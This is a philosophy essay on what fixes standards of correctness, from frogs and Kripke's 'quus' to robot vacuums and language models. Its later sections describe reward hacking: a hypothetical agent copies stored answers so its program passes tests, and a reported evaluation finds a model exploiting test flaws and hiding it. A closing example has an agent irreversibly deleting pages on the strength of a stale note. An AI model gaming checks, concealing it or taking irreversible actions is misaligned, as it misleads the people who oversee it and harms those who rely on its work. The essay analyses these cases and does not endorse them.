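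The example of the runner also supports the critics, because falling short of her mother's time is a failure only if somebody cares about that time. In *The Normativity Problem*, Cash (2008) thinks that functions depend on us in a similar way. He holds that meaning exists only within human practices, and that anyone who specifies a function precisely enough to allow for misrepresentation tacitly relies on those practices, especially the practice of giving people's beliefs and desires as reasons for what they do.

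The frog's history fits several descriptions of what its signal is for, so we need a basis for choosing one. Carolyn Price's defence of Millikan supports Cash's suspicion, because it relied on which reason for climbing a hill would be the better one for the kimu. Neander's account is less open to this objection, since Ewert could find out what a toad's visual system responds to without considering what it would be reasonable for a toad to do.

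Cash would rather use natural selection to explain how people and their practices arose in a world where no thought had yet been correct or incorrect. If he is right, it can't be literally true that a dinosaur once mistook a log for a rival, however well that would explain why it charged. This is a serious drawback of his view. We need human words to describe the dinosaur's mistake, but that doesn't make the mistake depend on us, since we also need human words to describe the log.

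### Does meaning something create an obligation?

Philosophers of language have a parallel dispute about words. Boghossian (1989), in *The Rule-Following Considerations*, claims that once a word means something, there are endlessly many truths about how a speaker ought to apply it. His reasoning has three steps:

1. A speaker means green by "green".
2. So it is correct for her to call a thing "green" if and only if it is green.
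3. So she ought to call a thing "green" if and only if it is green.

Few people dispute the second step. The third can't be right as it stands, because it would require the speaker to call every green thing "green". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Normativity of Meaning and Content* (2009) describes several ways to fix it. In one, Daniel Whiting replaces "ought to" with "may", so that the speaker is permitted to call green things "green" but not obliged to.

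Anandi Hattiangadi denies that any instruction follows from correctness, as do Kathrin Glüer and Åsa Wikforss in their joint work. They say that calling uses of a word correct or incorrect may only sort them into the true and the false, much as a farmer sorts eggs into brown and white. Whether anyone ought to have used the word in a particular way is a separate question.

Suppose a woman hiding a friend lies to the man hunting him, saying that her friend left in a green car when the car was red. Whiting would say that she had a duty to use "green" correctly, but that a weightier duty to her friend overrode it. Hattiangadi replies that a real duty, even a slight one, doesn't disappear just because people have no interest in fulfilling it. If two bored children call out the wrong colours of passing cars, and neither cares what is true, it is hard to find any duty they are neglecting, though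 Whiting thinks they are still neglecting a very small one.

Meaning can give people reasons when combined with what they want, but so can rain. It gives someone who wants to stay dry a reason to wear a coat, and nobody concludes that rain is normative. Hattiangadi, Glüer and Wikforss seem to have the stronger argument. All that matters about the woman's case is that her statement was false, that people usually want to hear the truth, and that she had good reason to withhold it. Boghossian himself later criticised the view that meaning is normative.

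If a false sentence doesn't break a duty merely by being false, then frogs' lack of duties is no reason to deny that their signals can be false.

### Plus and quus

Even if correctness prescribes nothing, something must determine which uses of a word are correct. Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) presents an argument for doubting that anything does, which Kripke found in Wittgenstein but did not endorse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) organizes its survey around Kripke's book.

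Suppose a woman has only ever added numbers below 57. Somebody asks her for 68 + 57, and she says 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant a different function, which he calls quus:

$$x \oplus y = \begin{cases} x + y & \text{if } x \text{ and } y \text{ are both below } 57 \\ 5 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Every answer she has given so far fits quus as well as it fits plus. If she meant quus, 5 is the answer that agrees with her past meaning, and 125 is a mistake. The sceptic doesn't question her memory, and he admits that his suggestion is wild, but he asks which fact about her makes it false.

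She might say that she learned a general method. To add two numbers, she counts out two heaps of marbles, pushes them together and counts the result. But she has only counted small heaps, so the sceptic can give "count" an equally strange meaning that differs from ordinary counting when the heaps are large. If she offers a rule for interpreting "count", he will reinterpret that too.

A more promising answer is that she was disposed to say 125 all along, even though nobody had asked her. One of Kripke's three objections to explaining meaning by dispositions is that her dispositions are finite. Some numbers are so long that she would die before she finished reading them, so she isn't disposed to give their sum. A function that matches addition for every number she can handle, and yields 5 for all the others, fits her dispositions as well as addition does.

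Simon Blackburn replied that ordinary dispositions also extend to cases that will never arise. A glass on a table in London would break if somebody struck it near Alpha Centauri, although it would decay long before it got there. Boghossian later argued that the glass could be physically identical near Alpha Centauri, whereas the woman might need a brain the size of the universe to add the longest numbers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that she would also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess with a brain like that, and we don't credit her with the potential to be world champion.

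The second difficulty is accounting for mistakes. A man who never carries when he adds gets 12 + 13 right, but says that 19 + 19 is 28 and 27 + 15 is 32. We want to say that he is adding badly. But if his dispositions determine what he means by "plus", he is computing some other function correctly. The same problem arose with the horse detector and cows at dusk.

Jared Warren (2020) tries to avoid this by counting only what people say when they are sober, rested and clear-headed. That excludes slips, but a clear-headed man can still have learned to add without carrying. We could say that the man isn't in a normal condition because he fails to carry, but then we are using the fact that he means plus to decide which conditions are normal.

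Kripke's third objection to dispositional accounts of meaning is that a disposition determines what someone will say, not what she should say. Hattiangadi, Glüer and Wikforss would say that this wrongly assumes that what someone means by a word implies how she ought to use it. But the man who never carries when he adds is still a problem for them, because his answers are wrong whether or not anyone ought to add correctly.

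Selected functions are a better basis than bare dispositions for saying which rule a system ought to follow. In 1990 Ruth Millikan answered Kripke with the example of male hoverflies, which chase passing females. How sharply a male turns depends on how fast the female's image moves across his eye. His ancestors' successful chases fit a simple rule relating that speed to the turn, but they also fit a rule with an exception at some speed that no ancestor ever met. Millikan argues that the exception plays no part in explaining why those chases succeeded, so the mechanism's function is to follow the simple rule. A male that departs from this rule at the untried speed has therefore failed, even if every living male would do the same.

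This relies on the idea that the best explanation of past success leaves out exceptions that played no part in it. David Lewis used a similar idea when he said that quaddition is a less natural thing to mean than addition because its definition contains an extra "or". A sceptic who doubts that simplicity has anything to do with meaning would have to raise the same doubt about every law of nature, since our observations of falling stones also fit a law of gravity that changes next Tuesday. For the woman, the relevant history is her schooling, where her method earned her good marks because it gives sums, not because it gives quums.

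### Agreement with other people

The answer that Kripke found in Wittgenstein describes when people are willing to say that someone means plus, rather than looking for a fact about the woman. We say this of a newcomer if his answers agree with ours often enough, especially on easy sums, and if his mistakes aren't bizarre. Someone who says that 68 + 57 is 115 has probably forgotten to carry, but we wouldn't understand how someone could say 5. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* explains that crediting people with meanings therefore involves a community whose members respond alike. This practice is useful because people need to coordinate. For example, someone buying five apples wants a grocer who counts as she does.

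On this account, we can't tell a mistake from a new meaning by considering one person alone. Other people make this distinction possible because they can reject an answer that seems right to the person who gave it.

But a community is finite too. There are numbers that none of its members could add, so if finiteness is a problem for an individual, it is also a problem for a community. All the members could also forget to carry. Kripke's account doesn't imply that 19 + 19 would then be 28, because it concerns when we may say that Jones means plus, not what the sum is, but nobody in the community would correct Jones for answering 28.

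According to Toribio, John Haugeland thought the main weakness of social accounts was that they can't distinguish what a community accepts from what is objectively correct. A person can disagree with everyone around her and still be right.

### What agreement leaves out

Suppose a trainer teaches a parrot to squawk "red" at red things as reliably as any person would. Its squawks agree with our usage, but Robert Brandom denies that it is calling anything red. In *Making It Explicit* (1994) and later work, he argues that to apply the concept a speaker must understand its consequences. She must be able to work out that a scarlet thing is red, and that a red thing is coloured and not green. She can also give a reason for her claim and withdraw it when someone gives a better reason against it. Brandom draws the same contrast between a thermostat that turns on the heating and a person who reports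 that the room is cold.

For Brandom, making a claim is like making a move in a game. The speaker takes on commitments, and other people keep track of what she is committed to and what she has a right to say. Someone who says "horse" commits herself to the claim that the animal neighs rather than moos, so she has to take the word back if it moos. The horse detector has no second state that its firing could conflict with.

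It is less clear what makes one set of commitments the right one. If the right commitments are whatever the other speakers would hold her to, we need to know what would count as a mistake on their part. The trainer who can't tell cows from horses at dusk would let a false "horse" pass, and so might a whole village of short-sighted people. Brandom accepts that we can't define the norms by what people penalise, because they can penalise the wrong things. He thinks there are norms at every level, so he doesn't try to explain them in purely causal terms.

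Donald Davidson brought in other people for a different reason. A creature's response has a chain of causes, running from a distant object through light to the creature's own nerves, and he thought nothing about the creature alone determines which of these causes it is responding to. When a second creature responds both to the same object and to the first creature's responses, an arrangement Davidson called triangulation, he took the relevant cause to be the one where the two creatures' causal chains meet.

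Adding a second horse detector only partly settles what the firing of the first one means. If the two stand on opposite sides of a field, different light reaches each lens, and the nearest cause they share is the animal between them. That helps with the distality problem, which is whether the firing represents the animal or something closer to the detector, such as the light. But a cow at dusk sets off both detectors, so their agreement doesn't make the firing mean "horse" rather than "horse or cow at dusk". If one has a better lens and stays silent when the cow passes, the two disagree, but their disagreement doesn't determine which of them is wrong.

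Davidson didn't think triangulation was enough either. He held that a thinker must grasp that she can be mistaken, and that this takes communication in a language. Claudine Verheggen defends a version of his argument, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that on her reading we can't explain where standards of correctness come from without assuming that someone is already committed to them. That may well be true of people who understand what a mistake is, but it doesn't explain how the first mistake was possible.

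Haugeland's own proposal, in *Truth and Rule-Following* (1998), is that people can be right or wrong about objects because they hold those objects to standards and refuse to accept results that violate them. Suppose a baker weighs 500 grams of flour and 300 grams of sugar, then finds that together they weigh 700 grams. She won't accept this, because she is committed to weights adding up. She looks for spilt sugar, checks that she read the dial properly and tries another scale. If results like this kept coming whatever she did, she would eventually have to doubt her understanding of weight.

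The scale registers 700 grams, and would do so even if weights didn't add up, because it has no expectation about what the total must be. The baker's commitment to weights adding up also makes it possible for everyone to be wrong together. If every scale in town showed 700 grams, her neighbours might all agree on the figure, but anyone who shared her commitment would know that something was wrong, which agreement alone would not reveal.

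In *The Natural Origins of Content* (2015), Daniel Hutto and Glenda Satne try to explain how practices like the baker's could begin. Mann and Pain report that Hutto and Myin think minds with content depend on social practices. This seems circular, because people seem to need thoughts with content before they can take part in a practice. Hutto and Satne reply that the first participants needed only Ur-intentionality, which means being directed at things and at each other without yet having thoughts with content. Creatures like this could imitate and conform. Some of them came to use shared symbols, and their thoughts gained content when they learned to hold those symbols to a standard.

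Imitation and conformity can't account for truth by themselves. Bauer (2015), in *Normative Characterization in Biological and Cognitive Explanations*, describes rats that pick up local food preferences from the smell of other rats' breath, and songbirds that learn the dialect of their neighbourhood. These animals conform but presumably make no claims, so Hutto and Satne need to say which further habits truth requires. The baker's refusal to accept an impossible total looks like a good candidate, but the more such habits depend on checking against the world, the less truth seems to depend on the community.

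### Wrong without being answerable

Toribio's three grades help separate the questions. A heart with a torn valve malfunctions, Haugeland's bird mindlessly misrepresents the butterfly, and the logician who misjudged the size of St Louis makes a cognitive error. Others can properly ask the logician to account for his error.

Toribio compares the grades to three kinds of defendant. A woman with senile dementia suffocates a baby, taking her for a wild animal, and the court excuses her because her mind isn't working properly. Her case also involves misrepresentation, which a malfunction can cause. A sane criminal who knows that he is breaking the law is at the other extreme. Ngok Keir, a man in Sudan, falls between them. He heard noises near his house, took them for a marauding monkey and threw his fish spear, killing a woman who was cutting grain. The court found him not guilty because monkeys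 often raided the crops there and it was legal to spear them.

Keir's acquittal depended on his having made a mistake. If he had known what was in the field, he would have been guilty. So a person can be wrong without being to blame, and we can't define being wrong as being answerable for an error. A defender of Brandom could object that only creatures who give reasons, as Keir does, can be mistaken, even innocently. But that needs a separate argument, because Keir's innocent mistake did not depend on his ability to defend it.

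The stronger views differ in how much they deny. Toribio allows that the bird is wrong and denies only that it is answerable. Hutto and Satne allow that an animal can miss its target, but not that it can be in a false state. Davidson denied that creatures without language have beliefs, and Brandom denies that the parrot's squawk has conceptual content, so neither would call a squawk at a green apple a false claim. Brandom seems to have good reasons to deny that the parrot makes claims. But if some other state of the parrot guides it to ripe fruit, his argument does not rule out that this state is sometimes inaccurate.

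Toribio argues, following Charles Taylor, that teleosemantics can't reach the highest grade. Saying "I'm sorry" after a quarrel may restore peace. An explosion down the street might also restore it, by frightening the two people into forgetting what they were arguing about, even though the explosion means nothing. The apology works because of what it means, so what words mean can't consist in what they bring about. Toribio says teleosemantics measures right and wrong by success in some task, so it can't explain the logician's error, which would be an error even if he never went near St Louis.

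This is persuasive against the view that meaning depends on present effects, but Millikan derives content from how earlier signals of the same type helped their consumers. A lucky explosion has no such history, and an apology can keep its meaning even when it fails to make peace. The logician's case is harder for her to explain. She would have to say that his false belief comes from mechanisms for combining words and drawing conclusions, and that these have a history of helping people even though this belief has none.

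### Animals, infants and the first rule

Biologists explain some behaviour by animals' mistakes. Bauer's examples include penguins that misidentify their young and birds that fly into windows because they misperceive the glass as open space. If being wrong took a community with rules, such explanations would be figures of speech, and we would need another account of why birds hit clean windows more often than brick walls. Even an account in terms of light and wing muscles would have to mention that the bird was in the state that usually goes with a clear path, and that the path wasn't clear. Rey (2007), in *Resisting normativism in psychology*, likewise notes that we explain the behaviour of many animals, not just people, by what they think and prefer. He opposes the claim that a theory of such states must bring in values that natural science doesn't need.

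The difficulty is greater with infants, because they join the community by being corrected. A toddler points at a cow and says "horse", and her father says "no, cow". To learn from this, she has to see the animal, notice what her father is looking at and hear what he says. If her sight and hearing could not be accurate or inaccurate before she learned the rules of language, it is odd that the correction works so much better when she has a clear view. Davidson and Brandom can say that she responds reliably to these things without yet representing them. But "reliably" then has to include a difference between her looking at the cow and her mistaking a shadow for one.

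Another problem is how anyone could follow the first rule. W. V. Quine pointed out that people can't have founded language by explicit agreement, because they would have needed a language to agree in. The same problem arises for a single person. If following a rule requires an intention to follow it, and having an intention with content itself involves following rules, nobody could ever start. Boghossian adds that applying a general rule to a particular case takes an inference, and that making an inference involves following a rule.

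Alexander Miller replies that someone with the right training goes from the rule to the action without making an inference. This fits how people add, but it makes the training more important than the rule, and training works on creatures that can't yet follow rules.

Hannah Ginsborg looks for something that is simpler than a rule but still distinguishes a speaker from a parrot. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she thinks that speakers mean something by a word if they are disposed to use it in a certain way and to regard those uses as appropriate. A child counting in twos may say "42" after "40" and feel that this is what comes next, although she couldn't state the rule. A parrot might say the numbers in the same order without that feeling.

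Ginsborg's account stops the regress, since the child needs no earlier rule. But it makes her own attitude the standard of correctness. The man who never carries when he adds feels that 28 is the appropriate answer to 19 + 19, so on this account he seems to be right by his own standard, with no other standard to make him wrong. Olivia Sultanescu similarly objects that what is correct has to be independent of how things look to the person concerned.

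### Could commitment rest on functions?

If social norms need a more basic foundation, Bauer suggests looking for it in correction rather than in functions, an obvious candidate. On his proposal, a norm needs a point from which things can deviate and an arrangement that brings them back, but the arrangement need not have a function. A dress code, for example, may survive long after it has stopped serving its purpose, simply because newcomers copy what they see and other people correct them.

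This proposal describes correction without assuming that anyone first judges something to be wrong. But it may count too much as correction, since a thermostat also corrects the temperature of its strip. Like Rosenblueth and colleagues' account of purpose, it needs a way to specify which deviation matters.

A history of selection could supply the "ought". Suppose that bakers who recheck impossible totals waste less flour and keep more customers, and that apprentices copy the successful ones. The habit of rechecking then has the function of catching bad readings, and a baker who ignores an impossible reading of 700 grams has failed to do what the habit is for. A baker's readiness to try another scale, and eventually to question her ideas about weight, could have a similar history. Haugeland would object that a person takes on a commitment but merely has a function. But people can come to take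 on commitments because doing so helped others before them.

This wouldn't explain why the baker has a reason to recheck. If her commitment is a function, and functional norms are descriptive, then "she ought to recheck the total" is no more binding than "the tapeworm's hooks ought to grip". Her reason may have the same source as the surgeon's. She wants the bread to rise, and she has told her customers what is in it. Toribio suspects that a natural account of this kind of normativity must wait for a natural account of responsibility, and the baker's promises to her customers seem a better starting point for that account than her scale.

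## What sets the standard for a machine: its design, its training or its use?

Many robot vacuum cleaners have a sensor underneath that keeps them from driving down the stairs. It shines infrared light at the floor and measures how much comes back. At the top of a staircase, little light returns, so the vacuum stops and reverses. But a black carpet can absorb so much infrared light that the vacuum also stops on a level floor, and its owner complains that it has mistaken the carpet for a drop.

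Whether the vacuum has got something wrong depends on what we measure it against. Even if we use the designers' specification, which seems the obvious standard, a product usually has several. Suppose the one for the sensor requires a stop signal whenever the returning light falls below a tenth of the usual amount, and the one for the whole vacuum requires it to clean every level floor. Then the vacuum has failed to meet its specification, even though the sensor has met its own and a repairer would find nothing to fix.

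If present use sets the standard, whether the stop counts as a failure varies from house to house. The owner wanted a clean carpet, so for her it is a failure. Her neighbour, who has the same model, has laid a strip of black carpet across the nursery doorway to keep the machine away from the baby, so in that house the same stop is a success.

A robot vacuum's own persistence doesn't help set the standard, because standing still on a carpet does it no harm. A flat battery doesn't kill it either, since somebody can charge it a year later and it will run as before, so returning to its dock to recharge is only a little like feeding.

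That leaves training, which is a candidate only if the vacuum learned to stop.

### How training could supply a function

Suppose a small neural network, rather than a threshold set by the manufacturer, controls the wheels based on the sensor's readings. In a test house, the vacuum approaches 500 edges and crosses 9,500 stretches of level floor. A training program takes off 100 points for each fall and 1 point for each needless stop, and repeatedly makes small changes to the network's connections that raise the score. After training, a weak reading stops the wheels.

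The connections have their present strengths because stopping at weak readings prevented falls. If we define selection as broadly as Garson does, preventing falls is their function. Suppose the test house had no black carpets. A stop on a black carpet doesn't prevent a fall, as the stops that shaped the network did, so it is a failure by the standard of training, whatever the owner or her neighbour wants.

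As with the frog, whether the network is also inaccurate depends on what determines the content of its state. If the content comes from what the stopping mechanism needed, the state means that there is an edge ahead, which is false on the carpet. If it comes from what the sensor could respond to, the state means that little light is coming back, which is true.

Training at least leaves better records than evolution. Nobody knows how much each snap benefited the frog's ancestors, but the training program specifies the penalties for falls and needless stops. If the vacuum had also come across 100 black carpets in the test house, stopping at weak readings would have lost it 100 points on the carpets but avoided 50,000 points in penalties at the edges. We would then know that the habit survived training because it prevented falls at the edges.

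### Can text connect a machine to the world?

The vacuum at least comes across real edges. A large language model is a network that learns mainly by predicting the next word, or piece of a word, in enormous amounts of text. Inside it, words become vectors, which are long lists of numbers. In 1990 Stevan Harnad asked how a computer's symbols could mean anything if the computer can only relate them to more symbols, like someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière ask the same question about vectors in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), and argue that some of them are about things outside language. They set two conditions for this:

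1. The state stands in an appropriate causal-informational relation to something in the world, so that it carries information about that thing.
2. A history of selection has given the state the function of carrying that information.

Coelho Mollo and Millière think the first condition is the easier one to meet. People who write about fire have usually come across it, so fires affect what they write, and what they write affects the network. This link is indirect, but so are many of ours. Most people have never been in contact with enriched uranium, they point out, yet can think about it because other people have told them about it. A language model's links to the world all depend on people, but that concerns how its states came to have their meaning, and doesn't settle whether they would still have it if nobody interpreted them.

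The second condition is harder to meet because predicting text seems to give a network a standard that is only about text. If the next word in a novel is "dragon", "dragon" is the right prediction. Coelho Mollo and Millière call next-word prediction the network's proximate function, and they look for ultimate functions that it performs by predicting words. Their main argument concerns preference tuning, a later stage of training in which people compare pairs of answers. Training then makes the preferred answer more probable and the rejected one less so. If people prefer the more accurate answer, training strengthens internal states because they help to produce accurate answers, so those states acquire the function of carrying information about the world. When they fail to do so, they misrepresent it.

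They argue, more tentatively, that prediction alone may be enough in some narrow domains. A network that predicts legal moves in a board game may come to keep track of the board, since this helps it predict the next move.

This account has its own version of Swampman, in which a computer fills an untrained network with random numbers that happen to match those of a fully trained model. The two networks would give identical answers, but Coelho Mollo and Millière say that the untrained one's states would have no content. They add that even a little training would begin to supply it. By contrast, a company that runs one trained model on a thousand computers has presumably copied its functions too, because each copy has those numbers as a result of the training.

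In *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024), Grindrod doubts that the functions a model gains in training are directed at the world. He also finds it odd that a relatively marginal procedure like preference tuning should determine whether a model has content, when models are already impressive without it. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that being impressive and having content are separate matters, since many simple organisms have states with content. That seems right, and a frog's signal would be an example of such a state. In a 2026 post about their paper, they add that fine-tuning, which includes preference tuning, has become increasingly central to what models can do.

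Wojciech Kryszak, commenting on that post, asks what makes a neural network different from an ordinary industrial controller. Engineers tune the controller's settings until it regulates something well, so they too keep whatever guides successful behaviour. On this view, the difference may be small. The controller's settings would have selected functions, and if one of its states carried information that made the regulation work, that state might have content as well. Anyone who finds this absurd needs a further condition, such as Shea's requirement that a system produce its outcome in response to a range of inputs.

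### The world or the people who mark the answers?

Even if training selects for something, it may not select for tracking the world. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, argues that a model trained only on prediction represents statistics about which words occur together, and that fine-tuning then redirects its states towards human beliefs, as people express them in text and in their judgements of the model's answers.

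This objection is serious because training on people's judgements favours answers that follow their beliefs over answers that follow the facts, much as the horse detector's firing correlated best with "horse or cow at dusk". Suppose people judge a model's answers to 1,000 questions and have false beliefs about 50 of them. They will approve of 950 answers if the model follows the facts, and all 1,000 if it follows their beliefs.

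Papineau's account of the vervets' alarm call doesn't help here, because it relied on the call bringing a benefit only when there was a real eagle. The model's 50 false answers get exactly as much approval as any 50 of its true ones. The common feature of the approved answers is that the judges believed them. The objection is weaker if the judges look things up or take measurements before deciding, but it still applies, because they will approve of whatever they end up believing.

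Florin Cojocariu makes a related objection in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?* (May 2026). He accepts that training is a kind of selection but asks what it tests a system against. A frog whose detector misfires goes hungry, so the world the detector is about also shaped it. Human raters score a language model's answers by comparing them with their own beliefs. The raters are in contact with the world, and the model's connection to it comes through them. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) similarly says that a model has access to truths about the world only through the people behind its data and feedback, who can easily distort them.

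Borrowing its standard from people may not stop a machine from getting things right or wrong, though. Breeders selected pointers for freezing at the scent of a game bird and didn't breed from pups that froze at the wrong things, so human judgement shaped this habit too. Yet a pointer that freezes at an empty bush seems to be mistaken about the bush.

Cojocariu could reply that the dog smells the birds for itself. He distinguishes causal ancestry from causal coupling. The frog's detector stops firing if the fly leaves, but a language model's stored numbers don't change when a fire goes out. He imagines settlers who take a language model from Earth to Mars, where there is no breathable air outside. The settlers' language changes as they get used to Mars, but the model keeps suggesting they step outside for fresh air. For Cojocariu, this shows that the model is a map of Earth carried to Mars.

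But a map of Earth can be wrong about Earth. The settlers would also get things wrong at first, because their sense of how hard something is to lift developed in stronger gravity. They would soon adapt, while the model would need new training or someone to enter its location. This is a large difference in the ability to correct mistakes, and Bickhard would think it decisive, but it doesn't show that the model couldn't make a mistake.

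Other writers look elsewhere for the source of meaning. *The outputs of LLMs are meaningless* argues that almost any expression has several possible interpretations, that only a speaker's intentions can select one, and that language models lack such intentions. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) considers whether relations among a model's states might match relations among things in the world. A match alone is not enough, because such matches are easy to find, as the cracks in the puddle showed, but the paper treats content as possible if the system uses the match. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) accepts that a model's words may refer, but only derivatively, through the human practices that shaped its training data.

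The worry about borrowing should be weaker for robots. Coelho Mollo and Millière note that, since the first version of their paper, companies have developed models such as Google's Gemini Robotics, whose training combines images, language, the robot's joint positions and records of its movements. At least some of these models' states persist because they help the robot achieve a particular result. A robot that learns from whether a cup ends up on the shelf doesn't need anybody's belief about the cup. But if it learns only to match a human demonstrator's movements, its link to the cup again depends on the demonstrator.

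Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that simply giving a language model a body or a camera doesn't achieve this. In SayCan, a 2022 system, a language model breaks an instruction into steps and a separate controller carries them out. The robot's successes and failures never changed the language model, so they gave its states no new functions. CLIP, a model that learns to match pictures with captions, is also a poor candidate for having states about the world, because its training rewards only matching.

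### Functions from deployment

All these arguments rely on the assumption that a machine's functions come from its history. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, a 2026 conference paper, proposes that they come from people's purposes instead. An AI system has a deployment function to do something if people design, deploy or use it for that. A chatbot that a company deploys to answer factual questions has the function of answering them, even if it learned only to predict text.

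A part's function is whatever it does that helps the whole system perform its deployment function. The vacuum's drop sensor helps it clean without falling by signalling edges, so signalling edges is the sensor's function. When the sensor sends that signal on a black carpet where there is no drop, it misrepresents.

One difficulty is that nobody designed the individual parts of a neural network. Hurshman (2024) argues that engineers have no beliefs about what such parts do, so their intentions can't give the parts functions. The paper replies with the example of Roman concrete, which is unusually durable in seawater because some of its minerals form tiny plates that resist fracture. The Romans could not have conceived of these plates, but they wanted concrete that would survive in the sea. Forming plates was the minerals' function because it helped the concrete do this. In the same way, a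 part of a network can have the function of tracking something even if no engineer knows that it does.

On this proposal, a network's past is irrelevant. The lucky random network's parts would have functions as soon as somebody used it to answer questions. The paper claims this suits researchers who study the insides of networks, because they mostly want to know how the parts contribute to the tasks people now use the network for.

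The standard depends partly on the machine and partly on its users. The users choose the purpose, but they can't simply decide what each part contributes to it, and they may be as ignorant of this as the Romans were. The neighbour with the strip of black carpet uses the vacuum to clean everywhere except the nursery. In her house the sensor helps by responding to edges and to black carpet, so its signal seems to mean "edge or black carpet". This is the kind of disjunction that causal theorists were trying to avoid, but she has created it deliberately. The signal is true at the nursery door. If she sells the vacuum to somebody with a black living-room carpet, the same signal will be false there.

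Her vacuum still has the function its designers gave it, since the definition includes design as well as use. So the signal at the nursery door seems to be false by the designers' purpose and true by hers. A defender could say that content is always relative to a function. We readily accept this about success, because the same outcome can suit one person and not another. It is harder to accept about truth, since we normally expect a report to be true or false no matter who is using it.

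The proposal isn't circular, even though it relies on people's intentions, which already have content. It concerns only AI systems, and people's intentions can get their content in some other way. But a deployment function can't give a machine a standard of its own.

### Passing the test without doing the work

Whether training or use sets the standard matters most when the two conflict. Suppose a hospital asks an AI agent, a language model that can act on a computer, to write a program that finds duplicate patient records. A scoring program tests the result on 20 sets of records, using stored answers. The agent finds those answers and writes a program that repeats them. Its program scores 20 out of 20 but doesn't find any of the hospital's duplicates.

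The agent has failed by the hospital's standard, and presumably by its designers' standard too. Whether it has failed by the standard of training depends on what earned rewards. Suppose 1,000 attempts passed during training, 900 through honest work and 100 through shortcuts like this one. Then "gets a pass" describes every rewarded attempt, but "does the task" describes only 900 of them. If the agent's habits survived because they earned passes, then it did what those habits are for when it took this shortcut. If no shortcut had earned a pass in training, we could say that the habits survived because they got the task done, and the shortcut would be a failure by this standard too.

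It isn't obvious that anything in the agent is inaccurate, since the state that guided it to the stored answers may have been accurate about where they were. The clearest falsehood is the score of "20 out of 20", which the hospital relies on because it is supposed to correspond to a program that works. Similarly, when the short-sighted trainer let the detector fire at cows, it was the trainer who was mistaken about the cows. If the agent also tells the hospital that its program finds duplicates, that statement is false too. If the instructions prohibited using the stored answers, the agent did something they forbid, although whether a rule can bind it is a further question.

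Judged by its deployment function, the agent failed, which is the conclusion most engineers want. But deployment functions are less useful for explaining why the agent did what it did. Knowing that shortcuts were rewarded during training helps predict that an agent will look for them. The state that tracked the stored answers is also a problem for the proposal. That state didn't help find duplicates, so it apparently had no deployment function in this task and represented nothing. Yet a researcher investigating the incident would especially want to say that it represented where the answers were. A defender could reply that the same state helps with legitimate tasks when the agent needs to find a file. That may be true of some states, but by this standard a state that responded only to weaknesses in scoring programs would still have no content.

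### Eleven hours or two hundred and seventy

In June 2026 the choice of standard made a very large difference to a measurement of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested the model to estimate its 50 per cent time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, the model exploited flaws in the testing setup, obtained answers it wasn't supposed to see and tried to conceal what it had done. It cheated at the highest rate of any publicly tested model.

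METR (2026) normally counts cheating as failure, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours (95 per cent confidence interval 5 to 40 hours). Counting cheating as success raised the estimate to more than 270 hours. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours (more than five years of full-time work).

A made-up example shows how the same attempts can produce such different results. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at each of four lengths of task:

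| How long the task takes a person | Honest successes | Cheating | Other failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 hours | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| 16 hours | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| 64 hours | 1 | 7 | 2 |

If cheating counts as failure, the model succeeds 70 per cent of the time at 4 hours and 30 per cent at 16, so it reaches 50 per cent at about 8 hours. If cheating counts as success, the model still succeeds 80 per cent of the time at 64 hours, and we can only guess where it would fall to 50 per cent. If we leave out the cheating, it succeeds in three out of five attempts at 16 hours and in one of the only three left at 64, which puts the 50 per cent point at about 27 hours. METR also had too little data left, since leaving out the cheating removed all its data for several of the most informative long tasks.

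Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* explains what the figures would mean. At 11.3 hours, the model would be roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, both from OpenAI's rival Anthropic. At 270 hours, it could do tasks that would take a person nearly seven working weeks. METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement of what the model can do.

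The three rules aren't equally good, even though what the model did is the same under each. The hours attached to a task are the time a person takes to do it honestly. If a model copies the answer to a 100-hour task, counting that as success gives it credit for a length unrelated to what it did. Someone worried about what an agent might do in a poorly guarded system has good reason to study how well it exploits weaknesses, but they would need a scale based on how hard those weaknesses are to exploit.

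### Which part of the loop was wrong?

With the vacuum and its sensor, it is fairly easy to say which part has a function. Many AI systems now run a language model in a loop where it searches for information, runs programs, saves notes and rereads them later. Coelho Mollo and Millière ask what carries the content in such a system, mentioning the model itself, the temporary state of the whole system, a planning component and the loop as it runs over time.

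Suppose an agent looks after a small company's website. On Monday it saves a note that the site makes a backup every night. On Tuesday somebody turns the backups off. On Thursday the same model starts afresh, reads the note and deletes some old pages, which nobody can restore. The model's trained weights haven't changed all week, and they were never about this company's backups. The note was true on Monday and false by Thursday. If it had said "on Monday, the site was making nightly backups", it would still be true, and the mistake would be in how the model used it on Thursday.

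In Millikan's terms, Monday's run produced a signal and Thursday's run consumed it. On her account, the signal can be false only if the two have a history that fitted them to each other. They have that history if the developers trained the model together with its notes, and training strengthened the ways of writing notes that helped later runs. They don't if the developers gave a notes file to a model that had already finished training. Similarly, in SayCan the robot's movements were no part of the language model's history. Without that history, the note might get its content from the ordinary meaning of its English words or from the company's use of the system, and either would make it false on Thursday, but for different reasons.

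Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that a theory for such systems may have to be modular, with different components getting their content in different ways. The search tool may get its function from a programmer, the model from its training, and the notes from how the loop uses them. The loop as a whole can fail even when every component does its job. For example, if the notes file is only supposed to preserve what the agent writes, it did its job all week even though the company lost its pages.

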